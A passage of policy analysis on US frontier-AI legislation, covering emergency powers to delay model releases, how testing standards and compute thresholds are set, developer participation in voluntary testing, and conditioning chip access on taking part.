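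Officials could also abuse a power to delay releases for political ends. The Institute for Law & AI replies that the government has already shown it will act without a proper statute. Even if the ban on Anthropic's models was justified, officials used powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. A law could require them to publish reasons, make an order expire unless they renewed it, and guarantee a quick hearing in court. But it would also make intervention routine and give officials more chances to favor one company over another. The SAFE AI Act's timing increases this risk, because the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would still be 18 months away.

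A statute can leave the choice of tests to officials or verifiers, so it need not freeze today's tests in place. In a statement published by Capitol Releases about the July FRONTIER Act, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports independent verification, favored a market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. For hacking, officials could start from the benchmark in Trump's order, as Just Security suggested. The threshold is harder to keep current. If Congress wrote 10²⁶ operations into law, it should also let the regulator change the figure.

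Finally, developers may leave a voluntary scheme if its rules are too demanding. Suppose that published replies raised the share of flagged models that developers fixed from 75% to 90% in the worked example. Testing would then stop 36% of dangerous models instead of 30%. But if the new requirement drove some developers away and coverage fell from 50% to below about 42%, testing would stop fewer dangerous models than before. A government should therefore begin with remedies that are easy for developers to accept, such as fingerprints and public lists, unless it is ready to make testing compulsory.

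A legal duty to take part in testing would stop companies from withdrawing, but a company might then move its work abroad. Belfield suggests making access to the most advanced AI chips conditional on taking part. Few companies make those chips, so a developer that refused would struggle to train a leading model anywhere the condition applied. The condition would also let officials cripple almost any developer, so it would need safeguards against abuse at least as strong as those for a power to delay a launch.
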